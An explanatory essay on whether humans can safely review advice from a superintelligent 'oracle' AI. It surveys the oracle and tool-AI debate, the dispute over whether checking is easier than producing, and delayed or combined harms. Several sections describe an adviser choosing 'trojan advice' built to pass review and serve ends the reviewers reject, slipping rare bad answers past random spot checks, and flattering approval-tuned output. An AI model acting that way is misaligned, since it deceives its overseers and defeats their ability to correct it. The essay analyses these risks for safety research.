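# Human review of advice from a superintelligent system, and the danger of trojan advice

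## What is a superintelligent adviser, and what is human review supposed to do?

A superintelligent adviser is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is much more capable than the best humans in the matter at hand, and whose only permitted output is advice. It has no laboratory, bank account or machinery, so it changes the world only when people act on its advice. AI safety researchers have discussed such systems since the 2000s, mostly under the older name "oracle", meaning an AI confined to answering questions. Human review is meant to let people draw on abilities far beyond their own while still making the decisions themselves. One person or a committee examines each piece of advice, works out what would follow from it, and accepts or refuses it.

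Suppose that a health ministry asks such a system for a treatment for a common cancer. The system returns a DNA sequence, a method for making the protein it encodes, and a dosing schedule. A committee of oncologists and toxicologists has three months to decide whether to approve the treatment. They can confirm that the protein resembles no known poison, that a factory could make it, and that it shrinks tumours in mice. These are the plan's obvious implications, meaning the consequences that reviewers can work out with the knowledge and time they have. The committee cannot work out what the protein will do to a patient's heart over twenty years, and if its members understood the biology well enough to predict that, they would have had less need to ask the system. A finance ministry reviewing a proposed tax reform, or engineers reviewing the drawings of an unfamiliar reactor, would be in much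 the same position. People consult the system because it is more capable than they are, but this difference in ability, called the skill gap, also makes its advice hard to judge.

### Why advice seemed safer than action

The name "oracle" came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the *Oracle AI* reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion took place. The main early treatment of the idea is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the available methods of controlling an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

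*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) reports that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. This is appealing because the user can read slowly, consult a colleague or switch the machine off. It is also a weakness, because users can be manipulated. Armstrong and his co-authors expected a superintelligent oracle to exploit "rivalries, institutional weaknesses and ethical dilemmas" more skilfully than any human could.

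*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to their article, argues that a safe oracle would be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want to build different values into an autonomous AI, but they could all accept an oracle that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. That specification is also much shorter, since nobody has to write down a whole system of values. Using a rough measure of complexity (the length of the shortest program that would produce the description), the paper estimates that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to achieve than a safe oracle, though it warns against taking the estimate literally.

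The argument depends heavily on the word "accurately". The instruction is clear when a question has a single checkable answer. Most requests for a policy or a design have no such answer, so the system must choose what to mention and what to leave out, and those choices have effects. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's work, observed that an oracle answering such questions is in effect "moonlighting" as a system that steers events.

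*Superintelligence 15*, an earlier instalment of the same reading group, summarises how Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished oracles from genies and sovereigns. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts autonomously, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. Builders who intend to confine a genie tightly may do better to give it no means of acting and ask it for blueprints instead. Bostrom thought it less clear than it looks which type is safest, partly because a system that awaits orders may depend on a single human. He also held that each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, if an oracle supplies working plans for a sovereign, its users are most of the way to having one.

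In practice, the types therefore differ in where people can intervene. A genie or a sovereign could offer a preview of what it will do, and a genie that previews every action and waits for consent is close to being an adviser. But an adviser's reviewers must carry out the plan themselves, which gives them more chances to notice a problem and takes more of their time. The reading group raised this concern about time more than once. If people are slow and scarce compared with AI systems, their employers and governments will be under pressure to remove them from the process.

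This literature also uses "oracle" in two senses. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* defines an oracle as "non-agentic question-answering AI", a system that pursues no goals. Bostrom's wider category also includes a rational agent whose only permitted actions are its answers. A pocket calculator is an oracle in the narrow sense, and superintelligent at arithmetic, but people use its answers without having a committee review them. The difference matters for review because an agent limited to giving answers might choose them for what they will cause people to do. "Superintelligent adviser" covers both kinds of system, because a reviewer who sees only the advice may be unable to tell which kind produced it.

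### The search behind the answer

The best-known early objection is that a system that answers hard questions is not much like a calculator. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with people who supposed that a question-answering AI "wouldn't need any goals at all". Very few of the possible responses to a difficult question are good answers. To find them reliably, a system has to choose which information to gather, which problem-solving strategies to try and, in Yudkowsky's picture, how to improve its own code. This amounts to a powerful search through an enormous space of possible responses. He was content to leave open whether the aim of that search should be called a goal. He thought people overlook the search because they judge by their own experience, in which someone who tells a stranger the time doesn't notice the work their brain does to answer.

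The second half of Yudkowsky's objection is that the people who receive the answers would be wielding "powers that no human being could have invented", with human minds and for human purposes. He compared them to politicians who can launch nuclear weapons that they could not have designed. An autonomous AI that shared human values would at least foresee the consequences of its acts and avoid the bad ones. An oracle might not model what its answers lead to, or might not weigh the results as people would, and then the reviewer alone would have to foresee the consequences. Yudkowsky did not claim that a safe oracle was impossible. He wrote in the comments that, out of respect for Bostrom's opinion, he reconsidered the idea every year or so and asked how much safety it would add.

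Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell revived the proposal in 2012 under the name "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the traveller to use or ignore. He sketched the procedure as a short program that turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and reports the best action with its predicted consequences. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) concentrates on the final step, the report, and uses the cancer protein as an example. If people ask why the sequence should work, the explanation depends on a claim about how the protein folds that they cannot verify themselves. A laboratory could make the protein and measure its shape, though, so long-run effects in patients would be a stronger example.

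Requiring plans to be understandable does not rule out harmful ones. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies, in terms that are easy to understand, that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction come true at no cost.

Several supporters of tool AI replied in the *Superintelligence 16* discussion that safety is a series of imperfect mitigations, and that a system that does nothing until asked is safer than one that acts unprompted. They argued that constraints would leave it too weak to do harm, whatever its goals. This is a fair reply about what the machine can do by itself, but people can also do harm by following its advice, and protection against that has to come from review. Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought about what people gain when a human "approves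 a suggestion" but had not made much progress in stating it precisely.

### A simple model of review

A little notation makes the question easier to handle. Let *a* be a piece of advice, and let V(a) be its true value: how good or bad the results of acting on it would be, by the reviewer's own standards, if the reviewer could see all of them. The reviewer cannot, and so forms an estimate V̂(a), read "V-hat", from the obvious implications. The rule is to accept the advice if V̂(a) reaches some threshold *t* and otherwise to refuse it. Refusal leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. The result of the whole procedure is then

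V(a) if V̂(a) ≥ t, and 0 if V̂(a) < t.

The committee approves or rejects a proposal based on its estimated value, but the outcome depends on its true value. Suppose the committee requires a benefit of at least 5 and estimates the benefit of the cancer protein at 10, so it approves the protein. If the protein also causes heart failure fifteen years later, a harm of 500, the true value is −490.

Review can go wrong in two ways. The reviewer may reject good advice, and the loss is then limited to the benefit that advice would have brought. Or the reviewer may accept advice for which V̂ is high but V is very low. If that advice concerns something like a vaccine for a whole population or a new kind of reactor, the loss has no such natural limit. "Failure of review" refers to this second case.

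Raising the threshold screens out advice that looks mediocre, but not advice that looks excellent and is not. To catch that kind, the reviewer has to bring the estimate V̂ closer to V by spending more time, running experiments or getting help. Alternatively, the reviewer can refuse any advice whose consequences they cannot fully trace. Applied strictly, that policy allows only plans that people understand completely, which removes much of the reason for having the adviser. How much the reviewer can improve the estimate depends partly on whether checking a proposal is easier than producing one, which is disputed.

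The model leaves out misuse, which is the separate problem of protecting everyone else from the reviewer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined somebody asking an oracle how to take over the world and receiving an answer that worked. V would be high by the asker's standards, and review would have succeeded.

### Honest error, approval-tuned advice and trojan advice

An adviser can produce advice with a high V̂ and a very low V in three ways, which differ in how it selects what to propose.

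An adviser makes an honest error when it picks the plan that is best by its own estimate of V and that estimate is wrong. *Superintelligence 15* describes how such an error can go unnoticed even when the user previews the outcome. Imagine a genie that tries hard to do what its user wants but has misunderstood the user's values. It can't describe the whole future, so it has to summarise. The user will notice the fatal detail only if the summary includes it, and the genie has no reason to include a detail that it does not recognise as important. The preview helps when the system recognises that a feature might matter to people but is unsure whether it does.

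Approval-tuned advice is advice selected because reviewers like it. The adviser in effect picks the plan with the highest V̂, so V affects the choice only where it shows up in V̂. The adviser need not intend to mislead anyone. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, a system built to maximise its users' happiness would end up persuading them to take drugs. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a milder and already familiar example. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) lists it among the systematic products of training chatbots to please their users.

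Trojan advice is chosen to pass review and then serve an end the reviewer would reject. If U(a) measures how well a plan serves that end, the adviser picks the plan with the highest U(a) among those that pass review, meaning V̂(a) ≥ t. The reviewer's standards limit the adviser's choice but are not its goal. The companion paper on oracle risks has an early form of the idea, in which the AI could offer "brilliant technology" containing undetectable "poison pills". *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) gives a clearer example. A person is building a bridge in a virtual world, and an "anti-aligned" oracle, whose aims oppose the person's, tries to get them to build it with a catastrophic flaw that is hard to detect.

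"Trojan advice" is a convenient label, not an established term. It comes from software, where a trojan is a program that hides a harmful function behind a useful one. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses "trojan" in the machine-learning sense, to mean hidden functionality inside a model. In trojan advice, the hidden part is in the plan, and a system without hidden functionality could produce it. Maynard uses "Trojan Horse" to describe how a chatbot's fluency and helpfulness lead people to lower their guard, because in a human speaker those qualities would be evidence of knowledge and goodwill. Nothing is concealed in his usage, since the fluency and helpfulness are real.

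How much protection a reviewer provides depends on how the adviser selects its advice. Suppose a million possible plans would get past the cancer committee, and ten of them are disasters. If the adviser's mistakes fall at random among the million, about one in 100,000 approved plans will be a disaster. An adviser that searches for those ten plans, and has the skill to find one, can propose it on the first day, and the committee will approve it even though it is just as careful as before.

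Spot checks have a similar problem. The companion paper recommends giving an oracle only questions that people could solve themselves with enough time, then exhaustively testing a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers. People should choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because a system that can deduce which questions they will test may answer those differently. This works well against honest errors. If all thousand answers pass, people can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the rest are bad. But an adviser that slipped in one piece of trojan advice per 10,000 answers would pass the same test about nine times in ten. Limiting the oracle to questions that people could solve themselves would also rule out the cancer protein, along with most of what anyone would want a superintelligent adviser for.

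## Is advice easier to check than to produce?

A reviewer does not have to know how to solve a problem to recognise the right answer. Someone who could never finish a hard sudoku can check a completed one in a minute or two. If most advice were like that, the cancer committee could safely approve treatments its members could never have devised, and the skill gap would matter much less. Yudkowsky and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, published opposite views on this in 2022, and later writers have mostly argued about the same few points.

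### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* gives reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, will kill everyone. Claim 28 is that an AI more capable than people in some field will consider options they would never think of, and that people cannot trace all the consequences of its proposals.

In claim 30, Yudkowsky argues that more effort would not close the gap. If the AI can bring about a result that people want but cannot achieve by themselves, it knows something they do not, namely that a certain series of actions leads to that result. People who try to predict the effects of those actions from their own knowledge lack the facts that make the plan work. If they could predict all the effects, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

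He compares the reviewer to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct design of an air conditioner. Nothing in the drawings is hidden, but that person still cannot tell why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics that nobody knew then.

Yudkowsky was mainly thinking of what he calls a pivotal act, a single action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stand-in example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. He concluded that no AI output is both powerful enough for such an act and simple enough for people to check before using it.

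For ordinary advice the argument is weaker. The adviser can supply the missing fact along with the plan, and people can test the fact separately. A medieval craftsman could compress air in a cylinder, wait for it to lose its heat, release it and feel the cold. He could also build the machine and feel the cold air without knowing any theory. Reviewers only need to rule out effects that would be bad enough to matter. Yudkowsky asks them to understand all of a plan's effects, which no committee has ever done for a new drug. Ruling out the serious harms can still be very hard. Several twentieth-century refrigerants damaged the ozone layer, and the craftsman could not have discovered that kind of harm by feeling the cold air.

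### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called the claim that people couldn't verify such proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, verifying work is much easier than generating it in virtually every field. He stated most of his disagreements without argument and added that this one was not central to his own hopes for AI safety.

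In the discussion under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, one commenter gave examples from experience to support the view that work is often easier to check than to produce. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them even when they could not have written it. The commenter thought these cases relevant because they are the ordinary situations in which people delegate work.

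Christiano also rejected the idea that safety depends on a pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could lower the risk through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of danger. He expected early systems to learn small tasks with short feedback loops and then combine those skills in large collaborative projects. If he is right, reviewers would mostly check modest pieces of work, and Yudkowsky's conclusion about world-saving plans would not apply to that work.

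He agreed with Yudkowsky, though, that there is probably no scoring rule that people would be happy for an arbitrarily capable AI to optimise as hard as possible. He was more hopeful about training in which the evaluation becomes more capable alongside the AI. So he was not claiming that a committee with fixed abilities could check any adviser, however capable.

Advice can also be easier to check than to produce and still take too long to check. Suppose that the best human team would need a thousand years to design the cancer protein, and that checking the design takes a hundredth of the effort. The committee would still need ten years to check it, but has only three months.

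### Where the sudoku comparison stops

Computer science has a precise version of this intuition. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as a standard example. A person can check a completed grid in 27 short steps, confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. A puzzle with 51 empty cells has 9⁵¹ (about 5 × 10⁴⁸) possible fillings. Good solvers avoid trying most of them, but finding the right one still takes far more work than checking it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes a more extreme case. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, anybody with a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them from the product alone is practically impossible, and much of the internet's security depends on that difficulty.

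Such problems belong to a class called NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, there is a fast checking program C such that

the answer for x is yes exactly when some short w gives C(x, w) = 1.

Here x is the question (does this puzzle have a solution?) and w is the evidence (the completed grid). The class P contains the questions a computer can answer quickly without w. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

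Wentworth points out that this supports human review much less than people suppose. Mathematicians define NP to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the lesson that checking is easier than producing applies only to such problems.

The definition also requires somebody to have written C. Wentworth later gave the example of a shopper buying a refrigerator, who can't write a program that returns "yes" only for the fridge that best serves their long-term values. The shopper couldn't even check a supposed proof that one fridge is best, because they don't understand their values well enough to tell whether its assumptions are right. One critic objected that this has nothing to do with NP. Even problems outside NP are exact computational questions, and nobody has turned choosing a fridge into one. If the shopper could write down a function that scored every fridge, choosing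 would be trivial.

The critic is right. "Is this advice good for us?" is not an exact question either, so beliefs about P and NP neither support nor undermine human review of the advice. Those beliefs apply only to the parts of a proposal that have a stated test, such as whether a protein binds to a particular receptor.

Even with an exact test, it can be harder to rule something out than to show that it exists. A correctly completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but a plan is safe only if no way of carrying it out leads to disaster. One participant in the discussion gave the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message. Anyone who finds a message can show it to others, but there may be no short proof that none exists. Reviewers of advice spend much of their time trying to rule things out.

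### Programs that halt

Wentworth also offered a case in which producing is easier than checking. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. For example, the program can print "hello" and end. But no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

To prove this, suppose that such a method existed, and call it H. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs for ever if H predicts halting, and stops if H predicts running for ever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

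Several readers replied that this proof is about methods that have to work for every program, while a reviewer has only one plan to judge. A reviewer can also reject a plan that is too hard to check. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program ever stops, so a customer who had asked for a program that halts could reject it and ask for another. They might accept only programs without loops or recursive calls, which always stop, but this would also rule out many useful programs.

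The right to refuse is a good answer to the halting example, and it applies to advice too. A committee that can't tell whether a treatment is safe can reject it. Wentworth responded that refusal helps only when reviewers know they can't tell. An adversary would look for a case that fools them into seeing no reason to refuse.

The commenter on the other side expected that someone could usually point out the trick afterwards. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had shown them where to look. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would rarely notice the tricks that are hardest to recognise. The commenter answered that, in software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking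 in. Reviewers can rarely demonstrate a flaw in advice about a new drug or a tax system so quickly. Another participant argued that, even in software, reviewers who fix every flaw they are shown still do not know whether any remain.

An answer can be much easier to check when evidence comes with it. Another commenter suggested the task of producing a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, but a person who receives only the product has, as far as anyone knows, no quick general way to confirm that it is a semiprime. The multiplication is the same as in Cook's example, and checking becomes easy again if the producer also supplies the two primes. So where a suitable form of evidence exists, reviewers have good reason to demand it and to refuse advice that comes without it.

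### One hidden property is enough

In 2024 Wentworth took the argument beyond computer science. He wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and that made his life worse. A badly placed screen, for example, makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle, and they adjust without thinking and feel sore hours later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expected AI work to go wrong in the same way, because people who delegate a task often don't know which features of the result to examine.

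Critics replied that Wentworth had not addressed Christiano's claim, which was that checking is easier than producing. They argued that hidden flaws in a chair show only that checking is not easy, and that few buyers would get a better chair by building one themselves. They also accused Wentworth of treating "some important properties are hard to check" as if it meant "most are".

Wentworth answered that he did not need the stronger claim. If people's survival depends on a system having a property they cannot check, they cannot safely delegate building that system, however easily they can check everything else. The same reasoning applies to advice. If a plan must have ten properties to be safe and the reviewer can check only nine, an adviser looking for a harmful plan can choose one that lacks only the tenth.

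Wentworth's argument is logically sound, and counting the properties that people can check does not answer it. But it does not show that any particular piece of advice has a fatal property that nobody can check. Most of his household examples are nuisances that the owner can fix, such as a sore neck that can be relieved by moving the screen. His argument is strongest for advice with large and lasting effects.

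### Can people check research done by AI?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, based a research plan on the more optimistic view. In *alignment mvp* (2022), he proposed building an AI to do alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, while people evaluated the results. (MVP stands for "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing.) The system would not need to be more capable than the best human researchers. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to think of a good one, and he asked what the best of 100 machine-generated ideas would look like, or the best of a million. He added that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they will also have trouble adopting good proposals from humans.

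In a comment on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, the LessWrong post that announced the plan, Wentworth objected that searching for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also favours proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The idea that a reviewer rated best out of a million would be advice tuned to win approval, and a larger sample gives unsound ideas more chances to look excellent.

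Another participant illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ of them were correct, an AI that picked among them at random would be right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Choosing for appearance alone could not improve those odds, but more scrutiny would. In a similar set of guesses, about 2¹⁵⁰ proposals might survive five years of an expert's attention, which would still leave about 10¹⁵ convincing but wrong proposals for every correct one.

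A defender of Leike's plan answered that the same count applies to human researchers, yet their promising ideas are not nearly that bad. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to capable people with no conscience. If they expected only a quick look, they would find fooling the reviewer easier than doing honest work, but under a long evaluation with well-informed critics, honest work would soon become easier. Wentworth replied that human researchers can examine their own reasoning and show it to others, and that a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. It might not be harder for an AI that reasons in an unfamiliar way.

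Leike conceded part of this. He thought people probably could not reject every bad proposal without help, though he did not rule out that they could when the proposals came from the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about people working with an AI assistant, which raises the separate problem of whether they can trust it.

In a further exchange, about cryptography, one participant thought that people were too easily convinced by informal arguments, and used the encryption standard AES as an example. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning what attacks a cipher must withstand. They had to learn how to check ciphers before checking became easy, and they still have no proof that AES is secure. His opponent maintained that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and they could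 both be right. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepted that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He still thought that evaluating academic research, including alignment research, was easier than producing it.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argued that whether advice is easier to check than to produce depends on the kind of research. Engineers can often see whether a score went up. Biologists have a harder job, but experiments constrain their theories. Mathematicians can check one another's proofs. In philosophy, forecasting and some political debates, people can only think and argue, and Carlsmith considers their record of reaching agreement much weaker. He puts part of alignment research in this group, including judging an overall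 safety strategy. He would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve the evaluation of the rest.

Carlsmith also noticed how much ordinary checking relies on trust. A manager's review of an employee's code may catch every accidental bug and miss the ones that the employee has hidden. The review works because the manager has reason to think that the employee isn't hiding any. People may have less evidence that an AI isn't hiding flaws in its work, and they may also lack the expertise to judge that work. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, and physicists might be in the same position if an AI produced superhuman string theory.

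In January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, but in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he limited his claim about checking to AI systems that do research at roughly human level. He expected people to be able to read and understand such a system's work because it is within their expertise. He wrote that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't understand what models are doing on many tasks, and that this problem is unsolved. His team had also made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite working on them for much of 2025. A reader added that reviewers could not isolate the errors, because small judgement calls run through all research, or rely on another model to catch them, because closely related models may make the same mistakes.

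Results are better when researchers can score the advice. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could devise training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. It measured how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each method closed. The agents' methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. People could judge these results without understanding why a method worked. But the score covers only failures that the researchers already knew to measure, so it provides little evidence about the hidden property that worries Wentworth.

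### What makes a task easy to check

A formal criterion does the most to make advice easier to check than to produce. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of this for software in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, where they show that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements already supplied. For the same reason, a machine can check a proof that no person could have found. But the criterion has to capture what people want, and nobody can write all of that down for a medical treatment or a tax reform.

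Where there is no formal criterion, quick feedback can partly substitute for one. Wei points out that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while users can quickly tell whether it works. But quick feedback can miss harms that take longer to appear. Hydrogenated vegetable oil seemed to work, and manufacturers had been selling it for decades before researchers established that the trans fats in it contribute to heart disease.

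Advice is also easier to check when its effects are local, because reviewers know where to look. Engineers can load a new bridge with lorries and measure how far it bends, whereas a finance ministry testing a tax reform would have to follow wages, prices and investment across a whole economy while other things are changing too.

People can check advice by trying it when mistakes are reversible. Carlsmith observes that researchers can start again if a flawed idea ruins an ordinary AI training run, but they might not get another chance if the case for a dangerous system's safety is flawed. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from this lack of further chances, and that people could solve the alignment problem if they had unlimited attempts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that fewer people now expect to have only one attempt, because developers have improved AI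 systems in small steps and corrected problems along the way, though Yudkowsky still fears that there will be too little time.

People can sometimes give a task more of these features. The health ministry could give the cancer protein to two hundred patients before offering it to two million, so that a mistake would harm fewer people. But if the protein causes heart failure after fifteen years, the ministry would have to wait that long to find out.

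## Why can a plan do harm after its obvious implications have been checked?

In 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration approved diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, for preventing miscarriage. Over the next two decades doctors gave it to millions of pregnant women. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women with vaginal cancers that doctors had almost never seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group. Later studies estimated that about 1 in 1,000 daughters of women who took the drug during pregnancy would develop this cancer.

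Researchers had known since the 1930s that oestrogens could cause tumours in mice, but nobody predicted a cancer that would appear in the patient's daughter some twenty years later. Nobody chose the drug because of this harm, and an honest adviser looking for a way to prevent miscarriages might also have proposed it.

In 1953 a team at the University of Chicago reported a trial of about 1,600 pregnant women, half of whom had taken DES, and found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage. Many doctors went on prescribing it. The trial probably would not have revealed the cancer even if the team had followed the daughters of the women who took DES for decades. There would have been about 400 of these daughters, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of them would develop the cancer is about two in three.

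Small trials are good at finding common, quick harms, but they miss harms that are rare, delayed, or appear only at full scale. If a finance ministry tests a rent subsidy on 200 households in a large city, rents stay where they are and the households are better off. If it then pays the subsidy to every tenant, landlords can raise rents and keep much of the money. A larger trial would give the ministry a better forecast but also expose more people to whatever goes wrong.

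The doctors who prescribed DES did not know a relevant biological fact. Reviewers can also miss a harm because it depends on a combination of steps, on events after they approve the plan, or on something they have no concept of.

### Facts that nobody knows yet

In claim 29 of *AGI Ruin*, published on the website of his research institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot inspect an AI's output and tell whether its consequences will be good. His reason is that the consequences depend on how the real world works, which people only partly know. His thirteenth-century reader of the air conditioner drawings lacks this kind of knowledge. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference page on LessWrong, calls an agent "strongly uncontainable" if it can use strategies that people would not expect to succeed unless they knew more facts about how the world works.

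The air conditioner is a weak example of dangerous advice because reviewers who cannot see why a machine would work will probably refuse it and lose only the cool air. Reviewers are in more danger when they understand why a plan works but do not know about something else it does. Engineers in the 1930s could explain every part of a refrigerator, but chemists did not work out until 1974 how the refrigerant could destroy ozone.

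Reviewers gain some protection by demanding an explanation of every part of a plan. This exposes steps whose only justification is that the adviser recommends them, and it brings out facts the adviser knows that reviewers can test separately. But the protection is limited, because an explanation of how a plan achieves its purpose can be correct and complete without mentioning the plan's side effects.

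Some fields are better understood than others. *Strong uncontainability* gives chemistry as a field where people can be fairly confident about what is possible. They have measured its rules precisely and know which physical processes produce them, so even an extremely capable agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, and new ways of influencing it have often surprised people. The page also notes that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain, and that it would be odd if the present generation were the first to have all the laws of nature right.

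A committee can rely more on its judgement about a chemical reaction in a flask than about the same reaction in a patient, but few plans are confined to a setting as simple as a flask. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly says that computers and games are part of "the extremely complicated real world" even when their own rules are simple.

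### Steps that are safe only separately

Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them produces a poisonous gas. A reviewer who approved each one separately would be right about both and still miss the danger. A plan with many steps has many combinations of steps that could cause harm in this way.

Suppose that the health ministry's adviser proposes a programme of 100 steps. The number of ways to choose k steps from n is

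C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!),

so there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of steps and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each combination, the pairs take 825 hours, or about 20 working weeks. The triples take more than 13 working years. Ten reviewers could share out the pairs and finish in about two weeks, but they would still need well over a year for the triples, and the committee has three months.

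Checking each step separately does little to show that the whole plan is safe, because steps can interact. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each safe on its own, and each pair of steps has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of interacting badly. There are 4,950 pairs, so the chance that none interacts badly is 0.999⁴⁹⁵⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The plan would almost certainly contain at least one harmful combination, even though the reviewers were right about every step.

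These numbers are invented, and most steps in a real plan are unrelated. Measurements exist for a much simpler kind of plan. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents whose memory, instructions and tools change as they gain experience. In their example, an agent manages bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group that may use the accounts on a list, and another adds a new account to that list. Either change is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to an account he should not be able to use.

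The researchers did not design any of the updates to cause harm. They kept only pairs in which each update was safe and useful by itself, and then applied both. In simulated banking tasks, 22 of 157 pairs (14 per cent) produced a violation that neither update had produced alone. The researchers also tested 138 sets of three updates in which each update and every pair had passed, and 15 of them failed. On a broader set of tasks the rates were much lower, at 19 of 1,243 pairs and 3 of 578 triples. So how often combinations fail depends heavily on how closely the parts are connected, but checking all the pairs did not guarantee that the triples were safe.

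Agents that write software can cause similar harm through a series of actions that each seem plausible. *SABER* (2026), a test of how safely such agents operate inside a project's files, found that this happened at an average rate of 21.0 per cent, ranging from 5.7 to 37.6 per cent across models. A person approving those actions one at a time might have found no reason to object.

Better certificates for the individual parts would not solve this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for AI agents, and the same proof works for keys and boxes. Suppose two boxes each contain something dangerous. Key 1 opens only box 1 and key 2 opens only box 2, so each key is harmless next to the other box. A list of safe objects that allows both harmless pairings must include both keys and both boxes, which means it also allows key 1 next to box 1. No list of separately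 approved objects can allow all the safe pairings and forbid the dangerous ones.

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) proves that plans joined in any order stay safe if each plan obeys a formal safety rule and nothing forbidden happens where one plan leads into the next. A speed limit is a rule of this type, because a lorry that stays below 80 kilometres an hour on every stage of a journey stays below 80 for the whole journey. "Do not damage the patient's heart" is different, because ten doses that are each too small to do damage can still do it together. Reviewers can check a plan piece by piece when their rule forbids particular actions, but not when it forbids a result that many actions contribute to.

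The large number of combinations is also less of an obstacle if people know how things combine. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a method that starts with what a system can already do, adds whatever the known rules of combination make possible, and repeats this until nothing new appears. A computer can do this quickly without trying every combination. Spera has a provisional patent on the method, and therefore a commercial interest in it, but the reasoning is standard in logic. The method would find the poisonous gas if someone had entered the rule about bleach and ammonia, but the committee has no complete set of rules to enter for a new protein in the human body.

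Another useful reply is to refuse any plan more complicated than its purpose requires. If the ministry can cut the programme from 100 steps to 20, the number of pairs of steps falls from 4,950 to 190 and the number of triples from 161,700 to 1,140. Reviewers can ask for a shorter version and strike out steps that nobody can justify. A strange step is also harder to overlook among 20 than among 100.

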